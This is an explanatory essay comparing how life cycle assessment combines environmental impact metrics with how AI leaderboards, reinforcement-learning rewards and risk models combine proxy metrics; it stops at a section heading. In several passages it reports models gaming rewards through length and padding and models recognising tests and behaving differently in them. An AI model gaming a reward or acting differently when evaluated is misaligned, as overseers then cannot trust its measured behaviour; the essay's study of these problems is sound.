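# Combining many proxy metrics into a single AI objective, with lessons from life cycle impact weighting

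## What does it mean to combine many proxy metrics into one score?

A proxy metric is a measurable stand-in for an outcome people care about but cannot measure directly. For example, exam marks stand in for learning, and kilograms of carbon dioxide stand in for the damage of a warmer climate. A combined score is a single number or ranking computed from several proxy metrics. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers routinely compute such scores. They average a language model's results on many tests to place it on a leaderboard, and they add several training signals into one number that the model is trained to increase.

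Environmental scientists faced this problem earlier in life cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. LCA practitioners have argued for decades about whether and how to combine kilograms of carbon dioxide, cubic metres of water and cases of disease into a single figure. AI designers can borrow from that argument, but only with care, because a training reward changes the system it scores, whereas an environmental score usually ranks products that already exist.

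### Four choices and a formula

Anyone who builds a combined score has to decide which proxies to count, on what scale, with what weights, and by what rule to put them together. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{x_i}{r_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the result on metric $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $r_i$ is the normalisation reference, the amount that counts as one unit on the common scale. Normalisation means rescaling metrics with different units so that we can add them. For example, dividing a result in kilograms by a reference in kilograms leaves a number without units. An external reference comes from outside the set being compared, such as the yearly emissions of an average person, while an internal reference comes from within it, such as the gap between the best and worst options.

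People use "weight" to mean two different things. An importance weight measures how much a metric matters in general, whatever its units or range. A trade-off weight is an exchange rate, the amount of one metric that is worth one unit of another. In the formula, one extra unit of metric $i$ adds $w_i/r_i$ to the score, so the exchange rates depend on the references $r_i$ as much as on the weights. Someone who considers all metrics equally important and sets every $w_i$ to 1 still fixes the exchange rates by choosing the $r_i$, perhaps without noticing.

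### One T-shirt, from emissions to points

LCA covers a product's whole life, "cradle to grave", to avoid what the European Space Agency's *Life cycle assessment* (2012) calls burden shifting, where a saving at one stage causes a larger harm at another. The European Commission recommends its own version of LCA, the Environmental Footprint method. A group made up mainly of clothing brands and trade bodies applied that method to a typical T-shirt in the *Product Environmental Footprint Category Rules (PEFCR) Apparel and Footwear* (2025). It reports the results per use, so a shirt that lasts longer does better.

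The first step is the inventory, a list of everything taken from the environment and released into it through growing the fibre and dyeing, shipping, washing and disposing of the shirt. Part of the list depends on assumptions about the owner's behaviour. Unless the shirt is mostly wool or another animal fibre, the rules set one wash for every two wearings and a 30% share of tumble drying.

The next step is characterisation. For each kind of impact, the analyst multiplies the amount of each substance by a factor that converts it into a common unit. *Updated characterisation and normalisation factors for the Environmental Footprint 3.1 method* (Andreasi Bassi, Biganzoli and colleagues, 2023) gives fossil carbon dioxide a factor of 1 and fossil methane a factor of 29.8, per kilogram. A product that released 100 grams of fossil carbon dioxide and 1 gram of fossil methane would therefore score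 129.8 grams of CO2 equivalent. The methane factor was 36.8 in the previous version, so even this step, the most scientific of them, changes when the science is revised.

The result is a midpoint, an indicator part-way along a chain of cause and effect. The EU method has 16 of them. An analyst can continue to an endpoint, an indicator of final damage such as healthy life years lost or species lost. *Midpoints versus Endpoints*, a summary by Bare, Hofstetter and colleagues of a workshop held in 2000, explains that endpoints make climate change and ozone depletion directly comparable, because both reduce years of healthy life. Endpoints belong to areas of protection, the broad things LCA seeks to protect: human health, ecosystems and natural resources. The EU method skips endpoints and goes straight from midpoints to normalisation.

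Its references are external. For each midpoint, $r_i$ is the world's impact in a year divided by the world's population, which for climate change comes to 7,550 kg of CO2 equivalent. One use of the T-shirt causes 0.196 kg, or about 26 millionths of a person-year. That is roughly what an average person causes in 14 minutes. The analyst then multiplies by the weights and adds up. Four of the sixteen impacts show what happens on the way:

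| Impact of one use | Midpoint result | Normalised (millionths of a person-year) | Weighted (millionths of a point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water use | 0.711 m³, adjusted for scarcity | 62.0 | 5.3 |
| Particulate matter | 0.0000000313 cases of disease | 52.5 | 4.7 |
| Freshwater ecotoxicity | 2.27 toxic units | 40.0 | 0.77 |
| Climate change | 0.196 kg CO2 equivalent | 25.9 | 5.5 |

The sixteen impact categories add up to 28 millionths of a point. Weighting moves climate change from seventh place to first. Ecotoxicity starts well above climate change but ends at about a seventh of its score. According to the European Commission's *Normalisation, weighting, and integration* (2025), climate change has a weight of 21% and toxicity about 2%, and these weights reflect both how much an impact matters and how reliable the data on it are.

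No measurement could settle whether 21% is right. The EU's Knowledge4Policy glossary entry *Weighting* (2021) states that weighting requires value judgements. The international standard for LCA reflects this. *Normalisation and weighting in life cycle assessment* (Pizzol, Laurent and colleagues, 2017) reports that the standard makes characterisation mandatory and the two later steps optional, and that it excludes weighting from studies that support public claims that one product is better than another. The clothing rules likewise forbid companies to use the single score in communication with consumers.

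### Leaderboards, and an example with three winners

An AI leaderboard goes through the same steps with less ceremony. The proxies are benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks with a marking scheme. In *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, each competition has its own metric, and for some of them lower is better. The benchmark's designers flip the sign of those, then subtract the worst model's result and divide by the gap between worst and best:

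$$\text{score} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Min-max rescaling gives the worst model 0 and the best model 1. Its reference is internal, meaning that the scale is set by the models being compared. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes it as a common choice for other indices too.

Benchmarks also differ in the rule they use to combine results. HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard for language models, used the mean score in 2025 and rejected the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) gives the reasons: a win rate depends on which other models are in the table, and small changes in a test score can move it a lot. Two benchmarks that test how well AI agents make software run faster depart further from the plain average. According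 to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), GSO counts a task as a success only if the agent's code is correct and at least matches the speed-up of a reference solution, while SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of the results, with a floor of 0.001 for each. Low values pull a harmonic mean down sharply, so ninety-nine results of 1 and a single result at the floor give 0.09.

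A hypothetical example shows how much such choices affect the result. Three AI systems have scores out of 100 on task success, refusal of harmful requests and factual accuracy, and the evaluator weights the metrics equally.

| System | Task success | Refusal | Accuracy | Plain mean | Mean after min-max | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 80 | 76.7 | **0.67** | 60 |
| B | 75 | 95 | 72 | **80.7** | 0.33 | 72 |
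| C | 80 | 82 | 78 | 80.0 | 0.57 | **78** |

System B ranks first on the plain mean, A ranks first after rescaling, and C ranks first if the evaluator judges each system by its worst result. The measurements and nominal weights are the same in all three cases.

The exchange rates explain the first reversal. In the plain mean, a point of accuracy is worth a point of refusal. Min-max rescaling makes a point of accuracy worth more than four points of refusal, because the accuracy scores span only 8 points and the refusal scores span 35. A's 8-point lead over B on accuracy then counts as much as B's 35-point lead on refusal. Judging by the lowest score removes compensation, the property of a scoring rule that lets a good result on one metric offset a bad result on another, so B's 95 cannot make up for its 72.

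The scores in the table are not enough to decide which winner is right. If they are percentages, A complies with four harmful requests in ten, and an evaluator choosing a chatbot for the public may well find it odd that any procedure puts A first. For an internal tool that receives only harmless requests, A could be the sensible choice. The same problem arises in LCA, where the main criticism of normalisation, according to Pizzol and colleagues, is that the choice of reference may change a study's conclusions.

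### Rewards built from several signals

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward function scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes "what you reward and how much" as one of the central difficulties.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) compares two sources for the score. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time. No such program exists for open-ended help, so developers train a second model on human preferences and use it to score answers. This reward model only approximates those preferences, and training can exploit its errors. A rubric gives such judgements more structure. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which concerns AI systems that research a question and write a long answer, each question has its own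 weighted criteria, and a judge model grades the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. Commercial developers use such criteria too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds them in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

Designers often add a signal because something went wrong without it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed languages in its answers when training included no reward for keeping to one, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) records. The finished reward can look very much like an environmental score. The one in *OmniVChat* (2026), for a model that holds spoken conversations about video, is

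$$R = 1 \cdot \text{correctness} + 0.5 \cdot \text{format} + 0.1 \cdot \text{efficiency} + 0.5 \cdot \text{style}$$

The efficiency term uses internal normalisation, which compares replies to the same input and rescales their values to run from 0 to 1. The style term gives no credit unless a reply meets seven criteria. Correctness has the largest weight, but format and style together can offset nearly all its advantage. If all the terms run from 0 to 1, a reply that is wrong throughout but has perfect format and style scores 1.0, while a fully correct reply that fails on both scores 1.0 plus at most 0.1 for efficiency.

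Weights like these rarely come from a survey or a panel. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) started with three weights of 1, then halved the one for answering in the right language so that it would not dominate early training. The choice of proxies can be even rougher. The reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) combines length, word variety and punctuation with a penalty for very short answers, but has no term for whether the medical explanation is true.

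One more piece of machinery is necessary. Many algorithms do not use the raw reward. They draw a group of answers to the same question and compute for each answer its advantage, which is how much better it scored than a baseline. In *Think Twice* (2026) the baseline is the group's mean reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

In this formula $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ (no longer a normalisation reference), $\bar{r}$ is the group mean and $\sigma$ is a scale computed over the whole batch. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The same work shows how a seemingly harmless preference for shorter answers can discourage correct ones. Wrong answers earned 0, correct answers of up to median length earned 1, and longer correct answers earned 0.5. In a group of eight with four short correct answers, three long correct ones and one wrong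 one, the mean reward is 0.69. The long correct answers fall below that mean, so training makes them less likely even though they earned a positive reward.

### Why people want one number

Some decisions require a single choice, such as which product to buy or which version of a model to release. When no option is best on every metric, somebody must weigh the metrics against each other, and a formula at least makes the weights explicit. One index is also easier for the public to read than a long row of indicators, according to the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the European Commission wrote with the OECD. The handbook also warns that an index "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions". A reader who sees only 80.7 for B and 80.0 for C would think the two systems were nearly the same, and would not know that B is the least accurate of the three.

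According to the handbook, aggregators think a single summary score captures something real and gets attention, while non-aggregators would publish a good set of indicators and stop there, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. LCA specialists seem to see merit in both positions. In a survey by Pizzol and colleagues with 216 complete responses, they rated normalisation and weighting as relevant for decisions but poor on robustness.

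An evaluator can publish the whole table of metrics without combining them, but the designer of a training reward usually cannot, because the advantage formula requires one number for each answer. Combining the metrics into that number weights them, even if nobody has thought about the weights.

### Ranking a thing and changing it

If the EU's weights are wrong, the T-shirt gets the wrong score, but the T-shirt itself doesn't change, and an analyst can later correct the weights and recompute the ranking. When a model is trained on a reward with wrong weights, the error changes the model itself.

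*How2Everything* (2026) compares models trained to write how-to instructions with and without a reward for staying close to the length of a reference text, which averaged 97 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). With the length reward, the model Qwen3-8B scored 48.6 on the paper's benchmark and wrote 97 tokens on average. Without it, the model scored 67.0 and wrote 149. The second version would rank far ahead on benchmark score alone, but the researchers regarded the extra length as a way of gaming the score and kept the length reward. However, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a length constraint held its model's results down, and that they improved further without it.

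Reward over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher measured reward still means a better result. It can fool a judge who looks at the whole answer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge model preferred a rubric-trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. But at most 1% of the answers it preferred passed the judge's own test for avoiding padding and repetition, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model.

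The difference between LCA and AI training is one of degree. The European Commission (2025) expects its clothing footprints to encourage more sustainable design, and a manufacturer who knows that toxicity counts for about 2% has a reason to work on something else. But the manufacturer makes each design change deliberately, and someone at the company knows the reason for it. A training run makes many small adjustments toward whatever raises the combined score, and nobody reviews them individually.

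## Should a score count the proxies or the outcomes they stand for?

One use of the T-shirt in the earlier example causes 0.196 kg of CO2-equivalent emissions. People care about these emissions mainly because of their effects, such as hunger, floods, disease and extinct species. An analyst can put the emissions into a combined score and leave readers to judge the harm, or can estimate the harm and score that. In LCA this is the choice between midpoints and endpoints. AI evaluators face a similar choice between reporting a benchmark result and reporting the damage that a system with that result could do.

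### From a kilogram of gas to years of life

ReCiPe, an LCA method from the Netherlands, gives results for both proxies and outcomes. The ReCiPe2016 report by Huijbregts, van Zelm and colleagues (2018) traces the effects of a greenhouse gas emission. The emission raises the gas's concentration in the air, the air traps more heat, the average temperature rises, and the warming harms people and ecosystems.

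The midpoint is set at the step where the gases trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of fossil methane traps 36 times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide (the EU's newer factor is lower). After this step the model treats all greenhouse gases alike, so it uses one constant per type of damage to convert from CO2 equivalent.

The constant for land species takes only a few numbers. A kilogram of carbon dioxide adds 4.76 × 10⁻¹⁴ degree-years of warming over a century. Each degree eliminates about 3.7% of species, a figure that comes from predicted extinctions of 2.8% at 0.8 °C of warming and 15.7% at 4.3 °C. The world's natural and semi-natural land covers 1.08 × 10¹⁴ square metres and holds on average 1.48 × 10⁻⁸ species per square metre, or about 1.6 million species in all. Multiplying these gives

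$$4.76\times10^{-14} \times 0.037 \times 1.08\times10^{14} \times 1.48\times10^{-8} \approx 2.8\times10^{-9}$$

species-years per kilogram, where a species-year is one species missing for one year.

For human health, the modellers multiply the same warming by the added risk of malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and flooding in each region, and by the healthy life years lost to those causes there. This gives 9.28 × 10⁻⁷ healthy life years lost per kilogram of carbon dioxide. If the T-shirt's emissions were all carbon dioxide, each use would take away about six seconds of healthy life.

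Six seconds is easier to grasp than 26 millionths of a person-year, but the six-second figure depends on how far ahead the modellers look and how well they expect people to adapt. Huijbregts and colleagues group these assumptions into three perspectives. The six seconds come from the hierarchist perspective, which follows scientific consensus. The individualist perspective is short-term and optimistic about technology, and the egalitarian perspective is the most precautionary.

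| | Individualist | Hierarchist | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| CO2 equivalent of 1 kg of fossil methane | 85 kg | 36 kg | 4.9 kg |
| Healthy life years lost per kg of CO2 | 8.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Healthy life lost per use of the T-shirt | 0.5 seconds | 6 seconds | 77 seconds |
| CO2 that harms health as much as 1 kg of fine particles | 7,800 kg | 680 kg | 50 kg |

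Health damage per kilogram differs by a factor of about 154 between the outer columns. The longer time horizon accounts for a factor of 47, because it includes more years of warming. The rest comes from the damage the modellers assume per degree.

With endpoints, the designer of a combined score can get a trade-off weight between two pollutants without asking a panel, at least for health. But that weight, shown in the bottom row, ranges from 50 to 7,800 depending on assumptions that a user of the finished score may never see.

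### The argument at Brighton

About 50 LCA experts debated the two levels at a workshop in Brighton, England, in May 2000, which Bare and colleagues summarised. Tom McKone of the University of California, Berkeley, described the choice as one between the reliability of midpoints and the relevance of endpoints. He said that fewer than 30 chemicals had data on cancer in humans and only about 200 had data from animal tests, so estimates for the rest were highly uncertain. Midpoint models are also easier to check. For example, a scientist can measure the acidity of water more easily than the number of species the acid affects.

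Midpoints cover more as well. In principle, a measure of ozone depletion takes in every effect of a thinner ozone layer, including damage to crops, marine life and the human immune system. Eco-indicator 99, a leading endpoint method at the time, left those three out. Bare and Gloria (2006), in *Critical Analysis of the Mathematical Relationships and Comprehensiveness of Life Cycle Impact Assessment Approaches*, later put the point into formulas. Simplified, they are

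$$I = \sum F \, P \, M \qquad\qquad D = \sum F \, P \, S \, M$$

Here $I$ is the midpoint result and $D$ is the damage. $M$ is the mass of a chemical, $F$ describes where it goes and who is exposed to it, $P$ is its potency, and $S$ is the severity of the effect. $D$ leaves out any effect without a severity score. Bare and Gloria add that severity always contains a value judgement.

Mark Goedkoop, who helped develop Eco-indicator 99, replied that many decision makers cannot relate to abstract midpoints. He argued that weighting is difficult enough without expecting panel members to model the damage themselves. A person who has to weigh ozone depletion against acidification must guess what each one does, and that guess will probably be less accurate than a model's estimate. Helias Udo de Haes of Leiden University, who argued for midpoints, accepted part of this. Much of the uncertainty in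 a midpoint method lies in the link to damage, which the method does not model.

Participants noted that a user of an endpoint model might be surprised to learn that its estimate of health damage from climate change consisted mainly of malaria, and might not share the value choices behind that estimate. Midpoints also involve value choices, as the methane row in the table shows, but the participants thought they involved fewer.

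Edgar Hertwich of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology warned that reporting only each product's range of possible harm can hide a clear difference between them. In an invented example, product A emits 10 kg of carbon dioxide and product B emits 12 kg, and each kilogram causes the loss of somewhere between 2 and 60 seconds of healthy life. The total loss is then between 20 and 600 seconds for A and between 24 and 720 for B. The ranges overlap almost completely, yet A is better whatever the true figure, because the same unknown multiplies both. Hertwich's remedy was to work with the differences between products.

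Workshop participants agreed that both levels help decision makers and called for tools that offer both in one consistent framework, though they knew of no working example. Fifteen years later, specialists at one conference session were more favorable to endpoints. *Session "Midpoint, endpoint or single score for decision-making?"* (2016) reports that most contributors thought that sound decisions often need endpoints or a single score, and that these may be better than letting decision makers choose the relevant impacts subjectively.

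### One building, scored both ways

Dong and Ng (2014) trace ReCiPe to the Brighton request in *Comparing the midpoint and endpoint approaches based on ReCiPe*. They used an earlier version of the method to score a kilogram of each of 23 building materials, which together cause over 99% of the environmental impact of the materials in Hong Kong's commercial buildings. At both the midpoint and endpoint levels, they normalised the results against world totals and added them up with equal weights.

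Within a single impact category the two levels ranked the materials identically, as they must when the conversion is a constant. Across all categories the order was still mostly the same, with some swaps. Structural steel scored worse than paint at the midpoint and better than paint at the endpoint. The apparent reasons for the scores changed far more:

| Material | Largest midpoint contributions | Largest endpoint contributions |
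|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Human toxicity 31%, marine ecotoxicity 22% | Climate change 51%, fossil depletion 36% |
| Structural steel | Marine ecotoxicity 38%, freshwater ecotoxicity 21% | Fossil depletion 50%, climate change 23% |
| Paint | Marine ecotoxicity 28%, human toxicity 26% | Fossil depletion 71%, climate change 17% |

Dong and Ng scored the materials of a 30-storey building that contained about 61,000 tons of concrete and 6,100 tons of steel. Concrete had a larger share at the endpoint, and steel at the midpoint. A contractor who looked at endpoints might therefore replace some of the cement with fly ash, while one who looked at midpoints might buy recycled steel. Dong and Ng also warn that a contractor could choose whichever level favours the materials already selected.

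The comparison between the midpoint and endpoint scores is imperfect because ReCiPe provides no midpoint weights. Adding normalised midpoints equally assumes that a year of the world's marine ecotoxicity matters as much as a year of its greenhouse gases. The endpoint model implies very different weights. For concrete, its normalised result for climate damage to health is about 100 million times its result for marine ecotoxicity. A panel that accepted the endpoint model would have given marine ecotoxicity almost no weight at the midpoint, and the two scores would have been much closer. Some of the rankings are also uncertain. In 500 simulated runs, paint's midpoint score averaged 0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.005, while reinforcing steel scored 0.030.

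Dong and Ng mention one other comparison, by Yi and colleagues in 2011, of ways to manage solid waste. The levels generally agreed there too, except when the categories covered left out the main source of impact.

### Benchmark scores and real harm

A benchmark score is something like a midpoint between an AI system and its effects on the world. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on tests of dangerous capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also warns that test conditions differ from real use, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. In cybersecurity, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) found no benchmark that tied particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model running a ransomware attack by itself.

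*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a simple route from score to harm:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = B \times C \times S$$

$B$ is the failure rate on the benchmark, $C$ is a measure of how often such failures lead to harm in practice, and $S$ is the severity of each harm. The aim is to get the order of magnitude right. Even this short formula can overturn a ranking, as two invented chatbots show:

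| Type of request | Requests per million chats | Harm per failure | X fails | Y fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1,000 | $10 | 20% | 5% |
| Fraud | 100 | $1,000 | 5% | 15% |

Y has the lower average failure rate, at 10% against 12.5% for X, but X has the lower expected harm, at $7,000 per million chats against $15,500 for Y. If only 10 people per million ask for help with fraud, however, expected harm falls to $2,500 for X and $2,000 for Y, which makes Y safer on both measures. The ranking by expected harm therefore depends on how often people ask for help with fraud, which no benchmark measures.

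Some researchers want policy to use expected harm anyway. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends it as the basis for limits on misuse, with benchmark scores only as indicators, but finds too little evidence to support a numerical floor for biological weapons. For rare events with little history, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the more modest approach of sorting likelihood and severity into broad bands instead of estimating exact probabilities.

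### From hacking tests to dollars

The most detailed attempt to build an AI endpoint concerns cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general procedure, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each one they estimated the expected loss per year in dollars:

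$$\text{yearly loss} = N \times A \times P \times D, \qquad P = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

$N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if every step $s_i$ does, so $P$ is the product of the steps' chances of success, each of which depends on the benchmark result $B$. Small improvements therefore compound: if an attempt has five steps, raising the chance of each from 50% to 60% raises $P$ from 3% to 8%.

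The researchers first set a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents, police and industry data, and a review of each model by one expert. They then chose two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for a system to find, exploit or repair. They ordered the tasks by difficulty and measured a system's ability by the hardest task it could solve.

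Experts then estimated what each level of ability would mean for attackers. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For each of ten factors and five levels of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

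Finally, a computer program repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the loss. This produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose further for a system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. But the estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, the only one with both human and simulated experts, the humans' estimated increase in losses was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates were so skewed by a few very bad possibilities that the average loss lay above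 the middle half of the simulated losses.

The two scenarios in which losses fell were espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time might get in the way of skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the worst cases and lowered the average. So some of the apparent fall in risk came from how they expressed their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but publish them so that other experts can see precisely where they disagree.

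### How far does the parallel go?

Measurements support much of the chain from carbon dioxide to warming, including how strongly the gas absorbs heat and how long it stays in the air. The evidence for the later links, to disease and extinction, is weaker but still comes from epidemiological and ecological studies. In the cyber model, the weakest link comes immediately after the benchmark. Murray and colleagues state that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's gain, so they asked experts.

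Researchers could get better evidence for some links by comparing how often attackers succeed with and without AI help. But such trials are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with state hackers and real espionage targets. They also measure only the systems that exist today. Criminals, defenders and police all react to one another, so a conversion factor that was right last year may now be wrong.

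CO2 equivalent works as a midpoint because a given amount of trapped heat does the same damage whichever gas trapped it. Benchmark scores lack this property, since two systems can solve the same number of Cybench tasks but different ones. Murray and colleagues list this as a weakness of their difficulty ranking. A benchmark score is closer to a measure of toxicity, where chemicals harm the body in different ways. Bare and Gloria found no common midpoint for toxicity, and the methods they describe either model each effect separately or use a rough index of potency.

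The case for scoring only the proxies is therefore stronger in AI than in climate accounting, but an average of benchmark scores still contains an unexplained judgement about harm. A wide range of estimated harm, with stated reasons, is more useful than that average for deciding whether to release a system. It helps little with training, which needs a score for each answer, because the cyber model produces one yearly figure for a whole system used by attackers.

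### Counting the same damage twice

Once a score counts outcomes, one proxy can affect it by several routes. In ReCiPe, CO2 equivalent contributes to damage to human health, land species and freshwater species. Let $c_{ij}$ be the amount of outcome $j$ caused by one unit of proxy $i$, and $v_j$ the weight of that outcome. Then

$$S = \sum_j v_j \sum_i c_{ij}\, x_i = \sum_i \Big( \sum_j v_j\, c_{ij} \Big) x_i$$

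The bracket is the total weight of proxy $i$, summed over every outcome it affects. A proxy can count towards several outcomes without double counting if those outcomes are separate harms, such as a lost year of health and a lost species. Double counting occurs if the same harm enters the sum by two routes, or if the designer also gives the proxy a weight of its own. For example, an evaluator who deducts points for a system's hacking score, and then deducts more for the cyber losses estimated from that score, penalises the same ability twice.

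Modellers in both fields avoid double counting by counting each effect in only one place. Huijbregts and colleagues left toxic effects on farm and urban soil out of the toxicity category because the land-use category already covered them. Murray and colleagues sometimes set an attacker's chance of evading defences to 100% because the chances of the other steps already accounted for evasion. But this approach can lose information. In some scenarios, Murray and colleagues also set the chance of successful reconnaissance (gathering information about targets) to 100%. AI can still improve reconnaissance, so the experts had to remember to raise the chances of the later steps to match. If they forgot, the estimate left out that part of AI's help to attackers.

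## How does putting metrics on a common scale change the ranking?

The designer of a score has to normalise the results before adding them up, whether they measure proxies or outcomes. The reference can be external, usually the yearly total for a region or the world, or internal, such as the best or worst option in the comparison. This choice can decide which option wins and leave the weights with almost no effect.

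### Why small totals make large scores

A product's impact is divided by an external reference total, so a total that is too small makes the score too large. Suppose a region releases 1,000 tonnes of toxic substances a year, but its statistics cover only 10 tonnes. A product that releases 1 kg accounts for a millionth of the true total, but the analyst calculates a ten-thousandth. The product's toxicity score is then a hundred times too high, while its climate score, which has a more complete reference, is about right.

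Data can also be missing for the product, which makes its score too low. In *Bias in normalization*, Heijungs, Guinée and colleagues (2007) considered several remedies and concluded that the only good one was more complete data. The gaps are worst for toxicity. As Pizzol and colleagues explain, climate change and acidification involve few substances, which are well monitored worldwide. Toxic emissions, however, are so poorly recorded that a product's inventory is often more complete than a region's.

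De Laurentiis, Amadei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring alternative normalization approaches for life cycle assessment*, compared two estimates of the yearly impact of EU consumption, one covering 1,402 substances and the other 78. The shorter list gave an ecotoxicity total about a hundredth as large. When they used the smaller total to score a tomato, a shampoo, a television, a car and a house, ecotoxicity became the largest part of every score. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2013), who added missing emissions to the American reference totals, which raised those for cancer, other human toxicity and ecotoxicity by factors of roughly 10,000, 1,000 and 100.

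A complete total can have a similar effect. The EU extracts few minerals, so a television's mineral use looks very large beside EU extraction and makes up 70% of the television's score when the categories are weighted equally. The more damage of one kind a region already does, the less a product's contribution to it counts, which LCA researchers call inverse proportionality. This is a problem if the people who set the weights were saying how much they care about toxicity or minerals in general, but not if they were judging the region's whole yearly impact in each category.

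### Five solar technologies and 1,000 sets of weights

*Sensitivity to weighting in life cycle impact assessment (LCIA)* (Prado, Cinelli and colleagues, 2019) tests how much the weights still matter after normalisation. It compares five solar technologies on the impact of producing one megajoule of electricity from a sloping roof. Three use crystalline silicon (single-crystal, multi-crystal and ribbon), one uses amorphous silicon and one uses cadmium telluride. The study scores all five with ten impact categories from CML-IA, a method from Leiden University, and separately with 17 from an earlier version of ReCiPe.

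They drew 1,000 random sets of weights, with every category equally likely to get a high weight. In each run, they also drew new impact results from the range of uncertainty in the data. They calculated rank acceptability, the share of runs in which each technology took each rank. If the weights mattered, the order should have changed often.

Prado and colleagues combined the results with a weighted sum, using either world or European totals as references, and also by outranking, which compares the options in pairs on each category. In their version, a gap larger than the category's average standard deviation counts as a full win, however large it is, and a gap smaller than half that standard deviation doesn't count. The table shows each technology's rank under each procedure and the percentage of runs in which it took that rank.

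| Rank | CML-IA, world | CML-IA, Europe | CML-IA, outranking | ReCiPe, world | ReCiPe, Europe | ReCiPe, outranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ribbon 79.4 | Ribbon 62.1 | Cadmium 65.2 | Amorphous 97.6 | Amorphous 96.7 | Cadmium 62.0 |
| 2 | Single 81.4 | Single 70.1 | Amorphous 43.5 | Ribbon 95.7 | Ribbon 77.1 | Amorphous 50.8 |
| 3 | Multi 87.1 | Multi 63.7 | Ribbon 36.2 | Multi 94.8 | Multi 59.3 | Ribbon 42.7 |
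| 4 | Cadmium 87.1 | Cadmium 63.9 | Multi 35.0 | Single 81.0 | Cadmium 32.7 | Multi 39.5 |
| 5 | Amorphous 98.0 | Amorphous 93.6 | Single 54.9 | Cadmium 81.0 | Single 72.9 | Single 58.8 |

With CML-IA and world totals, amorphous silicon came last in 98% of runs. Yet it beat ribbon silicon, the top-ranked technology, in seven of the ten categories and roughly tied with it in two. It lost only on marine ecotoxicity, the harm that toxic substances do to sea life, but that category made up most of the total score. With ReCiPe, freshwater and marine ecotoxicity dominated, and amorphous silicon came first in almost 98% of runs. An analyst could therefore have reported that amorphous silicon was either the worst or the best of the five under nearly any weights, depending on which standard method they had picked.

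Some arithmetic explains why the weights had so little effect. Imagine an option that is worse than its rival by 100 normalised units in one category and better by 1 unit in each of nine others. If $w$ is the first category's share of the total weight, the option wins only if

$$100w < 1 - w, \qquad \text{so} \quad w < \tfrac{1}{101}$$

With ten categories and random weights of this kind, the chance of a weight that small is $1 - (100/101)^9$, or about 9%, so the option with nine advantages loses about 91% of the time. The example is plausible, because normalised results in the solar study differed by up to two orders of magnitude.

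Outranking gave the same order with both impact methods, and no technology held any one rank in much more than 65% of runs. Prado and colleagues consider outranking a better basis for decisions because it lets stakeholders' values affect the result. They make a strong case against these particular normalisation references. But sensitivity to weights is not always desirable. If one technology really did a hundred times as much harm to the sea as another, outranking would hide this because it gives every clear gap the same full score. The study also changed two things at once, because outranking limits compensation between impacts as well as rescaling the results. To isolate the effect of scaling, the researchers would have had to keep the weighted sum and change only the normalisation.

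### The same categories, whatever the product

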